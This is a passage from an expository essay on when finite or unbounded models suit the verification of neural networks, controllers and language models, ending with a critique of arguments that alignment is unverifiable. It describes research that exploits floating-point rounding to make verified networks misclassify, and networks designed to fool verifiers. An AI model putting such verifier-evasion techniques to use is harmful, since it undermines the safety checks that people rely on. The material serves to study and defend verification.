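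These proofs still use unlimited precision. Every record of a halting computation tolerates some noise, but no single amount works for all records. The intervals get narrower with each step, and a larger counter value needs more of them in the same unit of time. If events had to be at least 0.01 apart, only about 100 would fit into one unit, so the counter would have a maximum. In the proof for rectangular automata, a counter value of 20 corresponds to a time difference of less than a millionth of a unit. Henzinger and Raskin note that their model differs from one with fixed precision, which often makes such problems decidable.

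Henzinger and Raskin's reachability theorem is consistent with Asarin and Bouajjani's because the two require margins in opposite cases. Henzinger and Raskin's model requires a margin when a state is reachable, so if one run reaches the state, all sufficiently similar runs reach it too. The algorithm for robust systems needs a margin when the state is unreachable, so that one of the finite graphs can prove that no run reaches it.

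### Digital memory in a noisy world

Ordinary digital memory is a more practical counterexample. Suppose a machine stores each bit in its own cell as a value close to 0 or 1, and regularly replaces each value $x$ with $\mathrm{clip}(2x-1/2)$, which is exactly 0 if $x$ is at most 1/4 and exactly 1 if $x$ is at least 3/4. An error of up to 1/4 disappears at the next correction, whereas in the number that holds a stack, it would grow with every pop. If the machine can always add more cells, it can run any program for any length of time despite constant noise. The halting problem for such machines is therefore undecidable, as it is for ideal ones.

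Larger errors require redundancy. If the machine keeps three copies of each bit and each copy flips independently with probability 1/1000, a majority vote is wrong about three times in a million. The error rate falls quickly as copies are added, so even a very long computation needs only a moderate number of them.

The decidability theorem for robust systems assumes a fixed number of coordinates in a bounded region, so it does not apply to this machine, which gains a coordinate with every new cell. Asarin and Bouajjani also have a theorem about noisy Turing machines, in which noise can change any symbol more than $n$ squares from the head before each step. Such a machine can rely only on the $2n+1$ squares around its head, which makes it a finite automaton. Real storage does not behave like this, because a file on a disk does not become less reliable while a program reads another part of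 the disk.

Noise is a good objection to proofs that store an unlimited tape in the digits of a few bounded numbers because, as Blanc and Bournez point out, such encodings must place different configurations arbitrarily close together. Whole numbers, such as the counters in Schilling and Zimmermann's network, stay at least one unit apart but have to grow without limit. The noise objection does not apply to the simulations by Li and Wang or by Schuurmans, whose memory consists of separate tokens or dictionary entries.

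### Learning problems that quantisation makes computable

Exact numbers also matter for what algorithms can learn. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that receive each real number as a series of better and better approximations. If the approximations so far are 0.0, 0.00 and 0.000, the number may be zero, slightly positive or slightly negative, and no finite number of approximations is guaranteed to settle which. An algorithm therefore cannot compute a classifier that assigns different classes to the two sides of a boundary unless there is a gap between the classes.

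Training a network raises a similar problem. Boche and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is a network that the algorithm cannot recover exactly from examples of its outputs. The theorem covers the common activation functions and most architectures with at least one hidden layer. The proof uses pairs of networks whose outputs are almost the same but whose weights are far apart, even after replacing them with other weights that produce the same outputs. A computable function of real numbers must be continuous, so a learning algorithm cannot respond to a tiny change in the examples with a huge change in the weights.

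Both problems largely disappear in the quantised versions, where data and weights are whole-number multiples of a fixed step. For any set of examples from a quantised network, an algorithm can find a network of the same architecture that reproduces them exactly. Every classifier on a bounded set of quantised inputs is also computable, because a program can contain a table listing the answer for every input. For images with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey, the table would have about $10^{1888}$ entries.

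This is consistent with the finite-state objection that impossibility results over the real numbers need not apply to digital machines. But the table only proves that a correct program exists, without giving a method for finding the correct answers.

Boche and colleagues also note that classification can still be undecidable if quantised inputs can be arbitrarily large. They show that learning algorithms exist in theory but do not offer a practical one. If the original problem is uncomputable over the real numbers, no algorithm can determine in general for which inputs the quantised version gives nearly the same answer. Quantisation can therefore turn an uncomputable problem into a computable one without any assurance that the computable problem's solution is right for the original.

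Learning can also be computable without quantisation. Boche and colleagues show that even over the real numbers, an algorithm can find a network that reproduces the examples to within any chosen error. The original learning problem is uncomputable because it requires an exact match. All of these results are about learning and classification, so they do not show whether a verifier can check a trained network.

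### Safe in exact arithmetic, unsafe when deployed

Modeling a system with real numbers can also make it look safer than it is. Many verifiers, including most of those in the verification competition, prove statements about a network as if it computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and usually rounds the result of each operation. A proof about the exact network therefore may not hold for the deployed one.

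Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested this on two small image classifiers. They started with 64 images for which a verifier had proved that no small change to the pixels could alter the classification. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove this, then searched for a small change that would alter the deployed network's answer despite the proof. They repeated the search for five standard ways of computing the network's layers, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method with large rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

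Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for borderline cases, so the share of 82 in 320 does not measure how often such proofs fail in ordinary use. But a proof that covers every permitted change has to be right about borderline cases too. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), in comparing its attacks with Jia and Rinard's, also reports violations for unaltered test images.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In the common 64-bit format, the next representable number after $2^{53}$ is $2^{53}+2$. If a computer evaluates $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ from left to right, the usual rounding rule turns $2^{53}+1$ into $2^{53}$, and the result is 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1, the exact answer. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a neuron in a large network may add thousands. Graphics processors divide such sums among many parallel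 units. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and can vary from one run to the next.

A verifier can allow for rounding and still get the deployed network's output wrong. Interval arithmetic, for example, calculates with ranges and rounds their bounds outwards. If it evaluates $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ from left to right, the first sum lies between $2^{53}$ and $2^{53}+2$, so the final result lies between 0 and 2. If it evaluates $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ instead, both bounds are exactly 1. Both ranges contain the exact sum, 1. But if the verifier uses the second order and the deployed network uses the first, the verifier proves that the result is 1 while the network computes 0.

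Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this problem affects the main methods verifiers use to calculate bounds. They also tested eight verifiers on networks they designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and each verifier missed at least one difference. These networks are deliberately extreme, so the experiment is mainly relevant to verifying networks from untrusted sources.

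If the order of addition varies, a configuration can have several successors, as with true randomness, and a verifier has to allow for all of them. If the order is fixed and known, Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic gives correct bounds when it follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown, the bounds must cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results is NP-hard.

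A margin helps here, as it does for robust systems. If a verifier proves that the correct class outscores every other by more than the largest possible rounding error, the proof also holds for the deployed network. Jia and Rinard found that a verifier with looser bounds, which could prove the property for 29 of 32 original test images, did not certify any of the borderline versions. But they warn that a guessed margin guarantees nothing, and they built a network that this verifier also wrongly certified. The margin must come from a proven bound on the errors of the particular implementation.

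Jia and Rinard also suggest quantising the computation. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided that no sum exceeds the range of the number format. The verifier then has to check the quantised network itself, because a proof about the floating-point version may not hold for it. For a single pass at fixed precision, this problem is NP-complete.

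## Choosing between the finite and the unbounded model

A verifier can treat the same computer as a finite automaton or as a machine with unlimited memory or precision. Neither choice is always right. Four questions help to decide:

1. Does the truth of the property depend on the memory limit?
2. Does the engineer know the limit, and is it small enough to use in a proof?
3. Must the certificate survive a change of hardware?
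4. Must the verifier handle every program, or only systems that someone has built to be checked?

The memory limit can change the answer, as it did for the two-counter program whose counter wrapped round. But a program with no print instruction never prints anything, however much memory it has, so including the limit in a proof of this would only make the proof longer.

A limit can be useful even if it allows far too many cases to enumerate. For example, knowing that no plane carries two billion people is enough to prove that a plane's 32-bit passenger counter never overflows.

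A search through the states of one machine establishes nothing about a machine with more memory, but a proof that doesn't use the memory limit applies to both. The undecidability theorems matter only if the verifier has to handle every program. Gumbau Mezquita, for example, defines a "universal alignment verifier" as an algorithm that decides whether any given program has the required property. Developers who submit their own design don't need such a verifier, because they can rewrite the design if the tool returns "don't know".

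The answers differ for four typical systems:

| System | Does the limit affect the property? | Is the limit known and usable? | Model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with five 8-bit inputs | Through rounding | Yes | Finite |
| Recurrent controller in a feedback loop | Mostly through rounding | Known, often too large to enumerate | Real numbers with an error margin |
| Language model with a fixed window | For some properties | Known, far too large to enumerate | Depends on the property |
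| Agent with external storage | Yes, if the disk fills up | Often unknown | Unlimited storage that can fail |

### A controller with five inputs

A feed-forward controller with five 8-bit inputs has $2^{40}$ possible input combinations, about a trillion, and no memory of earlier steps. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) tried every input combination to check a similar controller, one that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They added a step that rounds its five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) before they reach the network, which leaves $32\times41\times41\times4\times4=860{,}672$ combinations.

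One processor core computed all the outputs in 0.38 seconds for a small network and 0.87 seconds for a larger one. These outputs are enough to check any requirement about a single decision. At the small network's speed, processing all $2^{40}$ combinations would take less than six days.

The finite model fits here, and the real-number model is slower and less reliable. A verifier that treated the inputs as real numbers took 171 seconds to check one requirement for the larger network. Because of rounding, its proof might also not hold for the deployed network. Enumeration avoids this problem by running the deployed software, so Jia and Rinard call their results exact. The results are exact only if the controller adds numbers in the same order as during the check. Jia and Rinard evaluated the inputs in large batches, and batch size can affect that order.

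The proof also applies only to the controller with the rounding step, so the version that flies must include that step. The method does not scale to many inputs, because each additional 8-bit input multiplies the work by 256. With eight inputs, the same core would need about 260,000 years.

### A controller with memory in a feedback loop

The complete collision-avoidance system has memory, because its previous advice determines which of several networks runs next. It also gives new advice every second while the aircraft move, so checking each decision separately cannot establish that the aircraft never collide.

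In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched backwards from collisions. They calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks on rounded versions of those positions to see which would have led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier positions were left or the aircraft were too far apart for the system to be active. If the search found a path to a collision, they rounded more finely and tried again.

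They found collisions in the original, unrounded system, even though they assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. They proved the rounded version safe under stricter assumptions about the speed of the system's own aircraft.

This method rounds only the networks' inputs and leaves the aircraft's positions as real numbers, so the loop as a whole is not a finite automaton. Bak and Tran note that the backward search could in theory continue forever, although they never saw this happen.

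If a controller also carries 1,000 hidden values from step to step, it has too many states to enumerate, but an invariant over the real numbers can still work. Suppose a car moves towards a wall, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and decides once a second whether to brake or keep its speed. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. It can always stop in time if it starts with at least that much room and keeps its speed only when at least $v+v^2/10$ metres remain. At 20 metres per second, it must brake whenever the wall is less than 60 metres away.

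By induction, this rule keeps the car safe forever. The verifier only has to prove that the network follows the rule in each decision, whatever its hidden values are. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proves safety over unlimited time this way. It uses a logic for physical systems to establish which commands are safe, and a neural network verifier to check that the network chooses only those.

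Schilling and Zimmermann's undecidability theorem does not prevent such proofs, because it concerns a single method that works for all controllers. But the real-number model can mislead if it ignores rounding. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) therefore adds an opponent that disturbs the sensors, the computation and the commands, and requires the proof to hold against it. In the car example, if the distance sensor can be wrong by up to one metre, the car must brake whenever it measures less than 61 metres.

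### A language model with a fixed window

A finite automaton accurately describes a language model with a window of 128,000 tokens, but the automaton has far too many states for a proof to cover one by one.

The unbounded model can give contradictory answers, depending on its other assumptions. The blog post *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025) argues that GPT models cannot be Turing complete even with an infinite window, because the probability that the next token ends the text never falls below some fixed positive number, so the model eventually stops with probability 1. If that minimum is 1/1,000, the chance of a text longer than 10,000 tokens is at most about one in 22,000. But this argument assumes that the model picks tokens at random, while Li and Wang's transformers pick them deterministically and can run forever. Neither result matters for a product that cuts off every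 answer at a fixed length.

Some properties don't depend on the size of the context window. If the software removes a forbidden token from the list of options before every choice, the system never outputs that token. The proof relies only on the code that chooses the token, so it remains valid if the company enlarges the window.

The finite model is needed to determine whether a network will reveal a password from its prompt, because the answer can depend on the size of the context window. A network with a window of 128,000 tokens cannot read a password that appears 150,000 tokens back, but one with a larger window could reveal it. The limit on the window does not by itself make the question feasible to answer.

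### An agent with external storage

Suppose an agent must record every payment on a disk before making it. In a model with unlimited storage, every write succeeds, so every payment has a record. On a real computer, a write fails if the disk is full, and if the agent ignores the error, it makes a payment without a record.

A finite model with a 10-gigabyte disk includes this failure, but a proof for that model may not hold for a 20-gigabyte disk. A better model has unlimited storage in which any write may fail. This model includes everything that can happen on a real disk of any size. If the agent pays only after reading the record back from the disk, a short proof covers disks of every size.

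Such a model may include failures that never occur on a large disk, so the verifier could reject an agent that is safe in practice. The approach also helps little if the agent runs arbitrary programs it finds in storage, because predicting what each of them would do with unlimited storage is an undecidable problem.

### Why people treat finite things as infinite

The finite-state argument also applies to people, if brains have finitely many possible states. *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* makes this comparison to dismiss the claim that GPT is "trivially" a finite-state system because its window is limited. The comparison shows that the claim explains little, but not that it is false. Nobody would describe how a person does long multiplication by listing brain states. It is more useful to describe the method, which works for numbers of any length, and then add that people have limited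 paper and patience.

Computer scientists explain sorting programs in the same way. One simple program takes the items of a list one at a time and inserts each into its correct place among those already sorted. By induction, the sorted part is in order after every step, so the whole list is in order at the end. This argument covers lists of every length, while a table for lists of ten 32-bit numbers would need about $2\times10^{96}$ rows.

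Engineers still have to check a proof about the idealised model against the real machine. For example, many programs search a sorted list by repeatedly looking halfway between two positions. They calculate the midpoint by adding the positions and dividing by two. This is correct for whole numbers of any size, but with 32-bit integers the sum can overflow if the list has more than about a billion entries. Engineers can keep the inductive proof and add a separate proof that no overflow occurs.

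Walter Savitch's *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite* examines when it is useful to treat a finite set as infinite. Savitch starts from the fact that people will only ever encounter finitely many sentences, although linguists usually treat languages as infinite. He calls a finite set of strings "essentially infinite" if some infinite set has a shorter description and contains exactly the same strings up to the finite set's maximum length.

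For example, the even-odd automaton needs only two states to check whether a string of any length has an odd number of 1s. If it must also reject strings longer than 1,000 symbols, it needs at least 1,001 states, because it must track the length.

Not every finite set becomes simpler in this way. One example is the set of strings that consist of a word of 0s and 1s, the letter c, and the same word again. If the words have at most ten symbols, a finite automaton needs at least 4,094 states, and letting it accept or reject longer strings arbitrarily does not reduce the number. The best choice can also depend on the type of description. Savitch shows that when the second word is the first one reversed, the infinite version can be simpler to describe with a grammar but not with a finite automaton.

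Linguists have adopted both views. According to *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, many once believed that they faced an infinite variety of speech sounds, until the idea of the phoneme gave them a finite list. Most prefer the infinite view for sentences.

Infinite sets can also make computation easier. Linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. If the solutions have to be whole numbers, the problem is NP-complete, even when each variable can only be 0 or 1. If there is no real solution, there is no whole-number solution either, so a verifier can use the easier problem to prove that a bad state is impossible. This method may raise false alarms, though. For instance, $1\le 3x\le 2$ has the real solution $x=1/2$ but no whole-number solution.

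### Proving that programs stop

Undecidability theorems allow proofs about particular programs, though people often misread them as ruling such proofs out. A tool that tries to prove that programs stop can be both correct and useful if it may also answer "unknown". Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011), in *Proving Program Termination*, report that many people took Turing's theorem to mean that a tool can never prove that a program stops.

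A loop with two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, runs as long as both are positive. In each pass, the user either lowers $x$ by one and raises $y$ by one, or lowers $y$ by one. Both choices reduce $2x+y$ by one. Since this sum is positive while the loop runs, the loop must stop. A quantity that falls in every pass and cannot fall forever is called a ranking function. It proves that the loop stops for all starting values and user choices, without searching through states.

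Now suppose that whenever $x$ falls, the user may set $y$ to any number. The loop no longer has a ranking function with whole-number values, because nobody can say in advance how long it will run. Cook and colleagues explain a newer method that combines several simple measures. Between any two moments in the loop, $x$ has fallen if the user lowered it in the meantime, and otherwise $y$ has. Ramsey's theorem, a result in combinatorics, implies that an endless run would contain an endless series of moments at which the same variable keeps falling, which is impossible for positive whole numbers.

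Checking single passes is not enough to show that the loop terminates. If each choice lowers one variable and lets the user reset the other, one variable falls in every pass, yet the loop can alternate forever between (4, 5) and (5, 4).

Tools can find the separate measures automatically, which lets them handle large programs. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes a prover that can handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines and was tested on device drivers. *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011), a column in the same magazine as the 2011 article, calls such work "quite remarkable" in a field where unsolvability had once seemed insurmountable.

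Cook and colleagues note that termination is decidable for programs that use only fixed-width numbers and do not request more memory while they run. But two 32-bit variables have $2^{64}$ possible combinations of values, while checking the ranking function takes a few lines of algebra. The tool can also search for the function over a larger set of numbers than the program uses. Ben-Amram explains in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* that linear programming can find linear ranking functions in polynomial time for loops over the rational numbers. Such a function also works when the variables are whole numbers, although the tool may miss functions that work only for whole numbers.

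Language models can also judge whether a program terminates, but they can answer correctly without giving a proof. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* tested models on 2,328 programs. With ten votes per program, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, scored higher than all but the best specialised tool. But when they correctly answered that a program could run forever, only about 41% of their descriptions of an endless run passed an automatic check.

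### From hardness theorems to alignment

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that nobody can generally guarantee that an AI system behaves as intended under open-ended conditions. Some of his reasons concern monitoring and training, but one part of the argument relies on computational limits. For that part, he cites general results about verification and two papers that apply such results to alignment.

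Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that deciding alignment is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying the safety of sufficiently flexible systems is coNP-complete. The finite-state objection applies to some of the results that Großmann cites and not to others:

| Cited result | Does the finite-state objection apply? |
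|---|---|
| Properties of general programs are undecidable | Yes, if memory is fixed |
| Alignment is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures | Yes, if memory is fixed |
| Verifying unique-hard-attention transformers is EXPSPACE-complete | Yes, if the window is fixed |
| Checking finite systems against formulas about time is PSPACE-complete | No |
| Verifying one pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete | No |
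| Verifying the safety of flexible systems is coNP-complete | No |

Agarwal accepts the first part of this objection, noting that deployed language models with fixed windows and finite precision are not Turing complete in the required sense. The NP-hardness result is the relevant one for these models. The objection therefore removes the undecidability results from the argument but leaves several hardness results.

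Agarwal presents a second barrier, which Großmann describes as a limit on what finite observations can certify. The example is a system that outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold $\theta$. The system counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. The outputs of systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only for inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries an input in that range cannot tell the systems apart.

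This is a valid limit on testing from outside. But Agarwal defines a verifier as receiving the system itself, so it can read $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05. The paper's introduction makes the same distinction for sorting, where people trust a proof about the algorithm rather than a finite number of tests.

Großmann acknowledges that the hardness results concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. He still considers worst-case analysis "appropriate when asking for general guarantees", because a guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases. This argument mixes two kinds of worst case. A safety guarantee for one system must cover the worst input to that system, whereas the hardness theorems concern the systems that are hardest to verify. For example, verifying feed-forward networks is NP-complete in general, but checking all the rounded inputs to the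 collision-avoidance controller takes less than a second.

To reach his conclusion from these theorems, Großmann would have to show either that developers need one method for all systems or that the systems they want to deploy are among the hard ones. The second may be true of large language models, but the theorems do not prove it.

Yao goes further and concludes that a "safety-critical AI system" is logically impossible. Yao argues that safety engineering requires a complete list of possible failures, while people use AI only where such a list is impossible. Neural controllers with safety proofs are counterexamples, unless one excludes them from the definition of AI. In that case, the conclusion follows from the definition rather than from facts about machine learning.

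### From finiteness to practical verification

The opposite mistake is to infer that because a system is finite, engineers can verify its safety in practice. Yodaiken defends finite-state arguments without making this inference, as do Melo and colleagues. The inference fails even for small controllers. If enumerating every combination of five 8-bit inputs takes just under a week, doing the same for eight inputs at the same speed would take longer than recorded history.

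Proofs by cleverer methods than enumeration are sometimes possible, but finiteness does not provide them. The exact finite model can even be harder to use than the unbounded one. General software verifiers can in principle check a network's actual code, including every rounding step, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that attempts to use them on neural network code have had mixed results.

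Knowing that a system is finite also does not help in choosing the right property to verify or the right parts of the system to include. Researchers spent years verifying single decisions of the collision-avoidance networks before Bak and Tran found collisions in the complete loop. A correct proof that a network recommends a turn when an intruder is straight ahead does not show where the aircraft will be ten seconds later.
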